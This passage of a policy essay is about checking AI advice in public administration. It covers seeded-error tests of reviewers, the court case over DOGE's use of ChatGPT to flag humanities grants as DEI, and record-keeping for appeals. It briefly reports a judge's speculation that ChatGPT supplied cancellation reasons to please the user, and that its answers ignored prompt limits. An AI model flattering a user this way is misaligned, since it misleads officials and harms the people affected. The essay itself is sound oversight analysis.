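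Asking a second model to make the comparison might save staff time, but models often miss omissions. Fox and colleagues tested eight ways of having a language model score a note against a transcript. They recorded how often it scored a flawed note below an otherwise identical good one, which guessing would achieve half the time. The models succeeded in 79 to 94 per cent of pairs when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but in only 50 to 63 per cent when it was an omission. They did better if they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The better of two such methods still detected only 37 per cent of the notes with omissions, so a second model would probably have passed Ms Moran's summary.

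A manager can make the results of a blind re-decision look better by choosing simple claims or by letting the first official's team settle the disagreements. The second reading isn't blind if the AI summary is in the file. The EDPS warns that reviewing a sample after decisions take effect comes too late for anyone those decisions have already harmed. An office can avoid this by holding the sampled decisions until the second official has finished.

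The method is good at estimating how often the model is wrong and how many wrong decisions reach claimants. It measures the catch rate less well, because a sample of 200 claims would contain only about ten wrong recommendations.

### Withholding the advice at random

An office can also run the model on every claim but hide its output from officials for a few claims chosen at random. Comparing decisions made with and without the output shows how much the advice changes them. The trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, worked this way, and the Joint Research Centre's experiment also gave recommendations to only some professionals.

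Suppose the office processes 2,000 claims and hides the model's recommendation in 200 of them. Officials reach the same result as the model in 85 per cent of claims when the recommendation is hidden and 97 per cent when they can see it. The advice seems to change the outcome in at least 12 per cent of claims, give or take about five percentage points. If the two figures were the same, the model would probably be having little effect, and the office might reconsider paying for it.

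This comparison doesn't show whether the changes were improvements. Officials may have avoided their own mistakes or copied the model's mistakes. To find out, the office would again need a panel to determine the right answers for a sample from each group.

Officials can undermine the test by asking a colleague what the model recommended. They may also take extra care over claims that arrive without advice, because they guess that someone is watching, and the comparison then mixes the effect of that care with the effect of the advice. A manager could also distort the test by excusing the busiest team.

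Hiding a recommendation takes little effort, but hiding a summary means that someone has to read the whole file. Claimants in the two groups are also treated differently, which is fair as long as the office doesn't know which treatment is better and neither group waits longer. Once the results clearly show that one treatment is better, the office should stop the test and use that treatment.

### How airports plant false threats

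Seeded errors are known mistakes that an office places in the material reviewers check, to measure whether the reviewers find them. Airport security has an established version of this test. Bombs and guns are so rare that screeners hardly ever learn whether they would notice one, so many X-ray machines use threat image projection, which adds a stored image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The system records whether the screener reports the weapon and gives immediate feedback.

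Many countries require threat image projection, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Screeners at the European airport in the study found 88 per cent of the projected threats, compared with about 80 and 90 per cent in earlier studies. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

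These scores show how well screeners find projected images, which may be easier to find than real weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 such images. The screeners thought that 34 per cent had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They saw such problems in 65 per cent of the images of loose items in trays and 8 per cent of the images of bags. The researchers think the system still serves its purpose, because most of the images looked real. But a screener who learns to spot odd-looking images could score well without getting better at finding weapons.

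Testing can also fail for mundane reasons. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that nearly 14 per cent of airports sent no results from their projected images in 2013. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens US passengers, had left the system off on some new machines because the software was incompatible. Some older machines could not send results automatically, and staff did not send them manually. The TSA also did not analyse the results nationally.

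The TSA used the results to adjust its collection of images. It might replace an image that screeners nearly always found with a harder one, and reconsider one they often missed in case it was unrealistically hard. This is sensible, but it means scores from different years cannot be compared unless someone keeps the difficulty constant.

The TSA also sent people through checkpoints with hidden prohibited items. In 2015 it hired a contractor to repeat these covert tests at 40 airports where local staff had run them. Screeners did worse in the contractor's tests, so the earlier pass rates had probably been too high. The TSA was still investigating why, but it suspected that screeners had known about the local tests. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said it was hard to find testers the screeners would not recognise.

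A grant office would have the same problem if a team leader planted errors in her own team's work. She would know what her staff usually check, and they would soon recognise her style.

### Why people miss rare errors

People are more likely to miss a target when it is rare. In an artificial baggage search described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport screening and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that professional screeners miss rare targets too, so training does not solve the problem.

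Part of the explanation is that people become less willing to say that they have found something. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, both detections and false alarms fall, and people look at fewer objects before giving up. Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes an experiment that found the reverse effect, with false alarms rising when 98 per cent of bags contained a target.

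Reviewers can reasonably object less often when a model is accurate, because if errors are rare, reversals of correct outputs soon outnumber corrections. An office should worry instead about reviewers looking at less of the evidence, which is harder to defend.

A test with too many errors will therefore overstate how well reviewers catch them. If half the summaries in a training exercise are wrong, caseworkers will search them more carefully than they would in their ordinary work. The evidence comes mostly from people looking at pictures, so the same percentages may not apply to reading a file. But the pattern matches research on automation bias, in which people checked a consistently accurate system less well.

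The EDPS recommends threat image projection as a model for both testing overseers and keeping them alert, but the evidence that it keeps them alert is weaker. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier attempt to stop people missing rare targets, which tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having them work in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased the detection of rare ones, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not make readers more sensitive than having two people read each case. Because any gain in alertness is uncertain, an office should plant errors mainly to measure its reviewers' performance.

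### Errors planted in AI-written drafts

Researchers have used the same method on professionals who review text from a language model. The PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians could edit the drafts before "sending" them, and on average they missed two-thirds of the faulty ones. Each error got past at least 13 of the 20 physicians. Medical Economics reported that all but one physician sent at least one reply with an error. The participants nevertheless thought well of the drafts.

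These were qualified people working within their own field, and more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, probably a far higher share than they would expect from a good tool at work. But no real patient was waiting for an answer. The result is a good reason not to assume that a professional who edits an AI draft will notice its errors, though it doesn't give a miss rate for caseworkers.

Convincing omissions are hard to plant. Fox and colleagues tried to remove facts from clinical notes, then checked whether each fact was completely gone and the note still read naturally. Only 71 of 126 attempts passed. Many facts appeared in more than one place, so deleting one sentence often didn't remove the information. Someone who deletes the half-sentence about Ms Moran's bad days might overlook a later line saying that her sister helps her upstairs when she is unwell. A caseworker who read that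 line and correctly understood the situation would then appear to have missed an error.

Reviewers could do very well on a test that plants invented facts and wrong dates and still miss the kind of omission that led to Ms Moran losing her grant. An office may be tempted to use such a test because invented facts and wrong dates are easier to write than omissions.

### How many planted errors a test needs

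Small tests give imprecise estimates of how often reviewers catch errors. If reviewers catch 18 of 30 seeded errors, the observed catch rate is 60 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 42 to 75 per cent, so the office could not be sure that they find even half the errors. If they catch 60 of 100, the interval narrows to about 50 to 69 per cent.

A perfect score also leaves some doubt, as did the second reader's check of the summaries, which found no omissions in 60 files. Reviewers who miss 5 per cent of errors on average would still catch all 60 errors in about one test in twenty.

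Results for individuals are even less precise. If an office planted errors in 1 per cent of claims, an officer who reviews 35 claims a day would see about seven of them in a month. If he caught four, his true catch rate could be anywhere from about 25 to 84 per cent. The physician who corrected all four faulty drafts may have been exceptionally careful or just lucky. If all 20 physicians had a one-in-three chance of catching each error, the chance that at least one would catch all four would be about one in five.

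The office has to measure the false reversal rate separately, because it concerns correct outputs. It can have a panel examine only the outputs that reviewers changed, which would be 40 of A's thousand cases, and decide how many of the changes were mistakes.

### A test protocol for the grant office

Suppose the office has cut caseloads so that twelve officers now review 420 recommendations a day, and each has enough time to read the relevant evidence. The following procedure would test whether they catch errors.

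1. Someone outside the team has a random sample of claims decided blind, to estimate how often the model is wrong and what kinds of mistake it makes.
2. She writes errors that resemble those mistakes, including omissions. Experienced caseworkers confirm that each one would change the result and that a reviewer could find it from the file.
3. She places the errors in about 1 per cent of claims, at irregular intervals. Staff know that the office runs such tests but not when.
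4. The software blocks every letter, payment and file entry that results from a seeded error. The tester restores the true output before anyone makes the real decision.
5. Reviewers learn promptly which errors they caught and missed. Managers see results only for the whole team.
6. Before the test starts, the head of the office writes down the pass mark and what will happen if the team fails.

The second step takes the most skill, and the rate set in the third step keeps errors rare. If 5 per cent of the model's recommendations are already wrong, planting errors in another 1 per cent raises the total to about 6 per cent, an increase reviewers are unlikely to notice. Planting 100 errors at that rate would require 10,000 claims, or about 24 working days.

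The office should base the pass mark on how many wrong decisions it is prepared to issue. Suppose it will tolerate 20 per 1,000 claims, and the model makes 50 errors in the same number of claims. The office also expects officers to reverse about 0.5 per cent of correct recommendations, which adds roughly 5 wrong decisions. Reviewers can then miss no more than 15 of the model's errors, so they must catch at least 70 per cent, a standard Reviewer A would fail. To be reasonably confident that a team meets this standard, the office needs a better observed result, such as 80 of 100 errors caught, which gives an interval of about 71 to 87 per cent.

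Setting the pass mark and the consequence of failing before the test makes a bad result harder to explain away. Otherwise, a manager whose team catches 45 per cent of the errors can call that a promising baseline. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the British regulator's audit toolkit, asks organisations to document their sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance, and to report the results to senior management. It also suggests preparing a fallback, such as a return to manual work. If the grant office's team fails, officers could decide all proposed refusals from the file, without the model's recommendation, until the team passes a new test.

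Punishing a grant officer for missing three planted errors out of seven would mostly punish bad luck. Airports impose consequences on individual screeners, but a screener sees far more test images than an officer would see planted errors. Punishment would also encourage officers to warn each other about tests and to reject anything that looks slightly odd, which would raise the catch rate but harm claimants whose recommendations were correct. An officer who repeatedly misses errors may need help, but a manager should first look at the caseload, the screen and the training.

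The office should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model, and after several months in case officers have come to rely on it more.

### Whether to plant errors in live claims

A projected gun disappears from the screen after a few seconds, and the passenger usually loses very little time. A false statement about someone's health is more dangerous. If the office plants an omission in Ms Moran's real summary and the software block fails, she could lose her grant because of an error the office made on purpose. She would be right to be angrier about that than about an ordinary mistake.

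The argument for testing with live claims is that reviewers behave naturally only when they believe a claim is real. They may recognise an old file by its dates, or an invented claimant by an overly tidy medical history, and then check it with special care. Leaving review untested also harms people. Reviewer A misses 20 wrong recommendations in her thousand claims, and the affected claimants never learn that a test might have exposed the problem.

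Even so, an office should begin by placing copies of closed files, with names and dates changed, in the ordinary queue. This takes some work, but no current claimant then depends on software to block a wrong decision. If reviewers miss most of the errors in these copies, the office knows that its review is unreliable and doesn't need to run the test on open cases.

Planting errors in live claims might be acceptable when an error is easy to reverse and a delay does little harm, such as when checking whether a certificate has expired. The office should tell claimants in its general privacy information that it runs such tests, have someone check the list of planted errors against the list of restored outputs every day, and treat any error that escapes as a serious incident. It should not plant errors in live asylum claims, where one failure of the safeguards could lead to someone being removed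 to a country where they are in danger.

The test also deceives staff, even if only for a few hours. The deception is much easier to justify if staff know in advance that tests take place and their union has agreed to how managers may use the results. Screeners know that their machines project false images, and the system still works.

### Official results

Regulators have recommended testing reviewers with planted errors but have not published results of their own. The ICO's toolkit lists "mystery shopping exercises", which give reviewers deliberately misleading information, as an option to consider. The EDPS and the Dutch regulator make similar suggestions. The Home Office's asylum pilot cannot show what share of errors officials catch either, because specialists removed the defective summaries first.

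It is uncertain whether any government has published results from a seeded-error test of officials who review AI advice. Even the TSA, which has years of results from testing screeners with projected images, offers no public example, because GAO left the scores out of its report, citing secrecy and unreliable data.

An airport has a good reason for secrecy, because an attacker could use a list of the items that screeners tend to miss. A grant office has much less need for it and, even if it kept the details of its fraud checks private, could safely publish how many errors it planted, how many its reviewers caught, how many good recommendations they reversed and what pass mark it had set. The EDPS cites a proposal by the scholar Laux that institutions should share such test results as part of being open about how their oversight works. A tribunal hearing Ms Moran's appeal would learn more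 from those four numbers than from an assurance that a trained official reviews every case.

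## Keeping a record that shows who decided and why

To judge Ms Moran's appeal, the tribunal has to know what the model wrote about her, who read it, and why the official refused the grant. Published test results would show only how often the office's reviewers catch errors across many cases. In an American case about cancelled humanities grants, a court established such facts after officials had used a chatbot, but it came close to never learning them.

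### How ChatGPT came to sort the grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds research, books, archives and museums. In early April 2025, more than 1,400 people and organisations received letters cancelling their NEH grants, worth over $100 million in total. Three scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several grant holders sued in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for them on 7 May 2026 in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*.

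In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants related to "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as far as the law allowed. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated the DEI connection of every grant made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable. Two young men, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over the review. They belonged to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the Executive Office of the President. Neither had worked in government or assessed a humanities project before joining the administration.

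Fox put the 1,162 grants that staff had rated "not applicable" through ChatGPT, according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs' Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026). For each one, he submitted a short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with "Yes." or "No." and include a brief explanation, all in less than 120 characters, or about twenty words. Fox did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. He and Cavanaugh never read the grant applications.

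One of the grants was for a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to change their building codes and waste programmes. ChatGPT classified it as DEI because the industry had influenced municipal officials. Another would have paid to restore the oldest surviving building in Albany, New York, from the Dutch colonial period. ChatGPT's reason was that the work celebrated the architecture and culture of that period. The judge remarked that the Dutch settlers of Albany "were most assuredly not a historically marginalized group".

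Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings to produce a list of 1,057 "DEI" grants. Neither ChatGPT nor the staff had marked about 400 other grants as DEI, but most of those were also cancelled because the previous administration had awarded them. Only about 40 grants from that administration were kept.

### Whose decision it was

The law gives the NEH's chairperson the power to award its grants. Michael McDonald was acting chairperson in April 2025. Fox sent him the lists without telling him that ChatGPT had written many of the reasons. McDonald later testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel. When lawyers showed him some of the reasons, he agreed that several made no sense.

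The spreadsheet's layout made the omission worse. American Council of Learned Societies describes a "DEI Rationale" column in which some entries stated that NEH had identified DEI involvement and the rest were copied verbatim from ChatGPT. McDonald could see which entries came from his own staff, but the sheet did not show that a model had written the others.

On 1 April McDonald emailed Fox, asking him to spare any grant whose stated reason showed no connection with DEI, but conceded that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. Fox sent the letters from an email account outside the agency, and DOGE staff typed "/s/ Michael McDonald" at the bottom with McDonald's permission.

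In court, the government maintained that McDonald had made the final decision, and he testified that he "was the final decider". The judge did not believe this. McDonald could not explain why some grants had survived and others had not, and his own email contradicted him. She called his name on the letters "a fig leaf". A signature was already weak evidence of who decided under the older cases on delegation, and McDonald had not put his name on these letters himself.

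### Three holdings, and one claim left undecided

The judge declared the mass cancellation unlawful on three grounds:

1. It violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. DOGE had cancelled grants because it associated them with a viewpoint it disliked, or with the Biden administration.
2. It violated the guarantee of equal protection in the Fifth Amendment. DOGE had used race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation as criteria.
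3. DOGE had no statutory authority to select grants for cancellation or to direct that anyone cancel them.

Two grants about veterans illustrate the second ground. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans and "No" for a reading programme for veterans and others in West Texas. DOGE cancelled the grant for the discussions and did not flag the one for the reading programme as DEI.

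The judge did not decide the plaintiffs' claim that the cancellations were "arbitrary and capricious", which is a ground for setting aside agency decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act. Recent Supreme Court orders had made it doubtful that her court could hear the claim, and winning it would have given the plaintiffs nothing more. It can be mistaken for a fourth holding, perhaps because she wrote, when discussing equal protection, that the link between DOGE's criteria and the government's stated aims was weak enough to be "arbitrary or irrational", a phrase from a different legal test.

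Her order prevents the government from carrying out the cancellations but does not require it to pay the grant money immediately. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a summary of the litigation with a docket last updated in June 2026, lists the case as ongoing. It mentions an appeal that the plaintiffs brought in August 2025, after the judge had dismissed some of their claims. It is unclear whether the government has appealed against the May 2026 judgment or persuaded a higher court to suspend it.

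An appeal could well be decided on jurisdiction. The government argued that disputes about cancelled grants are contract disputes, which belong in the Court of Federal Claims, and it relied on two emergency orders from the Supreme Court. If a higher court agreed, the judgment would lose its force even if nobody challenged the account of how Fox had used ChatGPT.

### "The Government's chosen instrument"

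The government also suggested in its defence that if anyone had sorted the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. The judge answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the results. She compared the defence to that of a lawyer who files invented citations and blames the software.

She had to reject the defence to reach her first two holdings, so this passage carries more weight than a passing comment. She stated as a general principle that when the government adopts AI-generated classifications in its official actions, they are its own "for constitutional purposes". Other remarks about AI carry less weight. For instance, she wrote that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated question that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please him. That is plausible, but she had no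 evidence of how the model had arrived at its answers, and her ruling did not depend on this explanation.

She also found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had meaningfully reviewed ChatGPT's reasons. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name one grant that he had kept after reading ChatGPT's reason and disagreeing with it. A log of rejected answers is an imperfect measure of review, but it would have been his best evidence.

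The judge did not hold that officials are barred from using ChatGPT or must review its output in a particular way. Careful review would not have made these cancellations lawful, because the criterion itself was unconstitutional. ChatGPT had classified as DEI a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which a white mob killed Black Americans in Louisiana in 1873. Fox had considered that answer by the time he testified, and he agreed with it because the film was "focused on a singular race". Before using ChatGPT, he had searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and the judge treated that keyword list as discrimination too.

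So the case gives little guidance on how well a person must check a model, but much more on how people outside the office can find out whether a person checked it at all.

### Twenty-seven documents

An American court reviewing an agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act bases its review on the administrative record, which comprises everything the decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly. The agency assembles this record itself, so a challenger depends heavily on what it hands over. The agency cannot defend the decision with reasons it thought of later. English courts impose a similar obligation through the duty of candour, which requires a public body to explain frankly how it reached the challenged decision.

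The government first produced 27 documents, all from NEH, as the record of more than 1,400 grant cancellations. None identified the criteria for choosing which grants to cancel or the people who had applied those criteria, and none mentioned keyword searches, ChatGPT or any other automated process. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the plaintiffs alleged that the government had refused to search DOGE's records at all.

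On 18 December 2025 the court ruled that this was not the whole record and ordered the government to complete it. It also allowed the plaintiffs to question witnesses. The dispute continued until 13 February 2026, when the judge wrote "Produce the documents now" on one of the plaintiffs' motions.

The government eventually produced about 3,700 more documents, so the first 27 were less than 1 per cent of the total. The later documents showed for the first time that Fox had used keyword searches and ChatGPT. McMahon concluded that the government had not searched in good faith and that someone had misrepresented the first production to the court as complete.

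She relied on a 2019 case in which the Supreme Court rejected the official explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because it did not match the evidence. The Court said judicial review would become an "empty ritual" if judges had to accept contrived reasons. The standard cancellation letter had the same weakness. It said that the grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, and cited an executive order about shrinking the bureaucracy, but did not mention DEI, the reason for most of the cancellations.

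### What the disclosure changed

The same judge had considered the case in July 2025, when she knew nothing about ChatGPT and little about DOGE's role. Comparing her two rulings shows roughly how much the missing documents mattered.

| Claim | July 2025, before the disclosure | May 2026, after it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free speech | Likely to succeed | Succeeded |
| No statutory authority | Not shown to be likely to succeed | Succeeded |
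| Equal protection | Not yet part of the case | Succeeded |

The plaintiffs' free speech claim was strong from the start, even without the documents, and in July the judge had already suspended the cancellations while the case continued. But at that stage they could not show that the wrong people had probably made the decision. They added the equal protection claim only after seeing how Fox selected the grants. The disclosure seems to be why they won on the question of who had decided.

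The court had demanded the full record for the Administrative Procedure Act claim. It never decided that claim, but the documents then served as evidence for the others.

Documents alone might still have misled a reader. On 31 March 2025 Fox wrote to McDonald, "We're getting pressure from the top on this." Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed things up.

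Some evidence had disappeared by then because McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh had used Signal, a messaging app, set to delete messages automatically. The plaintiffs asked the judge to penalise the government for this. She criticised the practice but refused, because they had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone deleted them to keep them from the court. Her reasoning is fair in this case, but it would offer little help to a claimant with weaker evidence who lost because the messages were gone. That claimant would have to show what the messages might have contained, and harm to their case alone would not justify the heaviest penalties.

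These plaintiffs were national associations with experienced lawyers, and it took them a year. Ms Moran cannot question the senior official under oath or fight over documents until February. If her file does not already show how the office reached its decision, she will probably never find out.

### What the file should hold

Each thing the court struggled to establish corresponds to something an office could have saved at the time.

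| What to keep | In the humanities case | In Ms Moran's file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model and version | The judgment names ChatGPT but no version | The summarising tool and the version in use that day |
| Prompt | Fox's question survived in a spreadsheet | The instruction to the model, including the one-page limit |
| Inputs | Short descriptions, without the applications | The documents the model received, and any it could not read |
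| Output | Fox copied it word for word into his lists | The original one-page summary |
| Edits | Nobody could cite an answer that Fox had rejected | Any changes the caseworker made |
| What the reviewer opened | Witnesses had to testify that they had not read the applications | Whether anyone opened page 41 |
| Reasons | The standard letter did not mention DEI | Why the official thought Ms Moran could manage the stairs on most days |
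| Authority | Others typed the acting chairman's signature | The official's own approval, and the document that gives her the power |

The record needs to include the model's output as well as the prompt. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and suppliers replace their models, so nobody can count on recreating a 2026 summary when a tribunal asks for it in 2027. Asking the model afterwards why it left out the therapist's half-sentence does not help much either, because it would produce a plausible new text, which is not evidence of what happened.

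The office should also store each output with the exact prompt that produced it. Fox's question, which American Council of Learned Societies quotes in full, included instructions to avoid the phrases "this initiative" and "this description" and to answer in fewer than 120 characters. But ChatGPT's reason for rejecting the plastics history began "This description highlights", ran to about 175 characters, and ended with the tag "#DEI", which the question did not request. ChatGPT may not have followed its instructions, or Fox may have used another version of the question for some of the grants. A log with the time and prompt of every answer would show which explanation is correct.

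Recording the model's inputs matters most when the model writes a summary. If page 41 was a scan that the software could not read, the model never received the therapist's qualification, and the remedy is better scanning. If the model received the page but dropped the half-sentence, the same error may affect every other claim with a similar report. The tribunal would treat Ms Moran's refusal the same way in both cases, but the office needs to know the cause to decide which claims to reopen.

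Text generated by a model should stay labeled as such wherever it is copied. The caseworker may copy the summary into her draft, and it may then end up in the refusal letter, as ChatGPT's sentences ended up in McDonald's spreadsheet. A senior official who sees "climbed the stairs unaided" in the draft should be able to tell that a model generated those words and that nobody has checked them against the report.

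The entry on authority has to identify a person who acted, and a printed name doesn't show that the person did anything. If the official approves the refusal from her own account, the log at least shows when she, or someone with her password, approved it. The file should also include any advice against the decision. McDonald's email was so damaging because it recorded that he disagreed and that his disagreement made no difference.

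### Reasons written afterwards, or by the model

The reasons are the hardest of these items to trust. An official defending a refusal months later can sincerely remember giving it more thought than she did. Courts guard against this by preferring documents from the time of the decision, and an office can do so by having its software lock the reasons when the official approves the letter. She can add a correction later without changing the original.

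A time stamp does not solve the problem in the humanities case, because ChatGPT wrote all its reasons before the cancellations. The reasons were in the file, were specific to each grant, and looked like somebody's assessment. But no person had reached them by reading an application, and the letters did not use them.

Requiring written reasons will make this more common, because a busy caseworker can have the model write those too. A model can produce "Having carefully considered all the medical evidence, I find that the applicant's mobility is adequate" in a second. A rule that she must write the reasons herself helps only if somebody can tell when she has broken it. Software that compares her text with the model's output would have caught Fox, who copied the wording exactly, but it would miss a paraphrase.

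It is better to ask the official for something short that is hard to supply without opening the file, such as the page that counts most strongly against her decision and two sentences on why it did not change her mind. For Ms Moran, an honest answer would have led her to page 41. A model with access to the file could answer this too, so a manager should occasionally pick a decision from the same day and ask the official to talk through it. The conversation need not be hostile. An official who read the report will usually remember details such as the stairs. If she can't remember anything about the claim, she has probably signed too many that day.

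### Cost and privacy

Most of this record costs little to keep because software can save it automatically. Sixty pages of text contain perhaps 180,000 characters, so the text for 10,000 claims a year would take up less than two gigabytes, and the office keeps the original documents anyway. Officials' time is the larger expense. If writing the reasons takes three minutes per claim, it takes 500 hours a year, a little less than a third of one person's working time. That is a significant amount of time for an office with a backlog, but small compared with a year of litigation over documents.

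An office should keep the full record whenever someone will use the output to decide about a person, a payment or a policy, however routine the task seemed. Keeping the same record every time an official asks a chatbot to shorten an email would make no sense. But how the output will be used is a more reliable test than whether the task is routine, because an exemption for routine summaries, like the Australian finance department's, would probably cover Ms Moran's summary.

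Privacy is a stronger objection than cost. A prompt log for disability grants would contain thousands of medical histories, so a single theft could expose them all. The office can reduce that risk by storing a reference to each document instead of a copy, along with a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the document's contents that changes if anyone alters them. The summary and the reasons belong in the claimant's own file, under the same access rules as her doctors' letters. The office should delete them with the rest of the file, and never before the appeal deadline has passed.

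The log also records what staff do, down to the minute a caseworker opened a report. Officials have less claim to privacy in how they exercise public power than in most other things. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, when the government asked the judge in the humanities case to restrict videos of officials testifying, she refused, partly because the videos concerned their conduct in office. But a caseworker is entitled to know what the software records and who will see it.

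Heavy logging could drive officials to tools that keep no record. An official who knows that a tribunal may read her questions to the approved chatbot might ask the awkward ones through a private account on her phone. Officials' use of Signal for government business suggests this worry is realistic. The office needs an approved tool good enough that staff prefer it, and a clear rule against putting a claimant's information into any other tool.

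### Asking for chatbot logs

People who are not suing can request official records under freedom-of-information law. In March 2025 the magazine New Scientist used the British law to obtain ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. His department had refused a request for his whole history because it mixed personal and official use, but granted a narrower one for what he had asked in his official role. He had asked, among other things, why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on.

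The disclosure shows that a department can treat a minister's prompts as official records, but it is not evidence that requests for prompts usually succeed. The Home Office has refused to disclose the prompt used to produce its asylum summaries. That prompt is used for thousands of claims, so it matters far more to the people affected than a minister's questions about podcasts. Campaigners and journalists have obtained more by requesting rules and guidance, such as the Australian finance department's policy on recording AI use.

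A request also has to reach whoever holds the record. If a historian had asked NEH in April 2025 for all its ChatGPT prompts about her grant, staff could have replied in good faith that they had found nothing, because nobody at the agency knew that Fox had used ChatGPT.

She would have had no better luck with DOGE. When a court in a separate lawsuit allowed some inquiry into whether DOGE only gave advice, the government went to the Supreme Court and argued that this advisory role exempted DOGE from the Freedom of Information Act. McMahon saw the outcome there as a reason to doubt that anyone could test DOGE's status in practice. In her own case, the evidence showed that DOGE itself had decided which grants to cancel.

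Wherever one body runs a model and another signs the decision, the adviser could again argue that the disclosure law does not apply to it because it decides nothing. The law does cover the decision-maker, but the decision-maker does not hold the prompts. An office that takes AI advice from another department or a supplier should require in writing that it receives the prompt and output with every recommendation, and should keep both as its own records.

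### Registers of algorithms

Some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use, so that people know what to ask for. In Britain, central departments have to describe certain tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records on the register in January 2025, about a year after the government made the standard compulsory. The number may have grown since, but nobody can calculate what share of the tools the register covered then, because there was no complete list of them.

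Auditors could estimate how complete the register is by taking a random sample of decisions, asking the officials which software they had used, and checking how many of those tools were on the register. Finding 12 of 40 tools there, for example, would be more informative than knowing the total number of entries.

Even a complete register would miss cases like Fox's, because it lists only systems that a department has bought or built. Fox used a general chatbot for a few weeks without telling the agency. Banning unapproved tools and checking the department's network traffic would be more likely to uncover that kind of use.

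A register entry also describes a tool only in general terms. Ms Moran could learn from it that the grant office summarises files with a language model, what the model is for, and perhaps how often it makes mistakes. That would give her a reason to ask for the summary of her own file, but she should not have to ask. The office already has the summary, the list of documents the model received and the official's two sentences of reasons, and it could enclose all three with the refusal letter. Ms Moran could then compare the summary with the therapist's report before the appeal deadline.

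## Who answers when the advice was wrong

Suppose Ms Moran receives the summary with her refusal letter, spots the missing half-sentence and wins her appeal. She then asks who was responsible for the refusal. The senior official says she relied on a summary that looked complete. The supplier says its tool summarises documents and doesn't decide grants. Nobody would hold the tool itself responsible. If the official and the supplier are both right, no one has to answer for the months that Ms Moran, who is disabled, went without her grant.

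Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He started from the common view that people are responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to foresee roughly what it will do. A machine that keeps learning while in use may behave in ways its maker did not program and its operator could not predict. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that no one is responsible, in the traditional sense, for some of the harm they do.

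Applied to AI advice in government, the argument has four premises:

1. The official could not have known that the advice was wrong.
2. The developer did not make the decision.
3. The model cannot answer for anything.
4. There is nobody else who could answer.

People who make the argument often don't state its last premise. Matthias was also writing about machines that act by themselves, whereas an official has to act on advice before it can harm anyone.

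### What the official could have known

The official only had to detect the missing half-sentence, which is easier than predicting that the model would drop it. No one could have predicted that particular error, but anyone who uses a language model at work in 2026 has heard that it can invent things and leave things out. That is reason enough to check, just as an accountant audits invoices without knowing which ones are wrong.

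Whether a check could have found the error depends on the case. An invented football match is easy to look up, but Ms Moran's missing half-sentence was hard to find in three minutes. An official who sees only a score, without the data behind it, may be unable to find the error at all. Ms Moran and that official both have a good excuse, but their cases raise the question of who allowed only three minutes for the check or bought a tool that hides its data.

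Long before officials had AI advice, the American political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) that ignorance excuses an official only if she was not negligent in remaining ignorant.

An official who could not have known about the error has a defence against blame, but she is still accountable for the decision, because she can tell a tribunal what she read, how long she spent on it and why she trusted the summary.

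### What the developer decided

The supplier is right that it did not refuse the grant, but it can be asked to justify the decisions it did make, such as whether the summary would include page references and whether to test the tool for omissions. SCHUFA argued that it only prepared decisions for lenders, but the EU's highest court did not treat that argument as decisive.

The difficulty is mostly practical. Ms Moran has no contract with the supplier, so she may have no way to make it explain anything. The office does have a contract, but it may have agreed to terms that limit the supplier's liability or never asked for the right to see test results.

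### Whether there is nobody else

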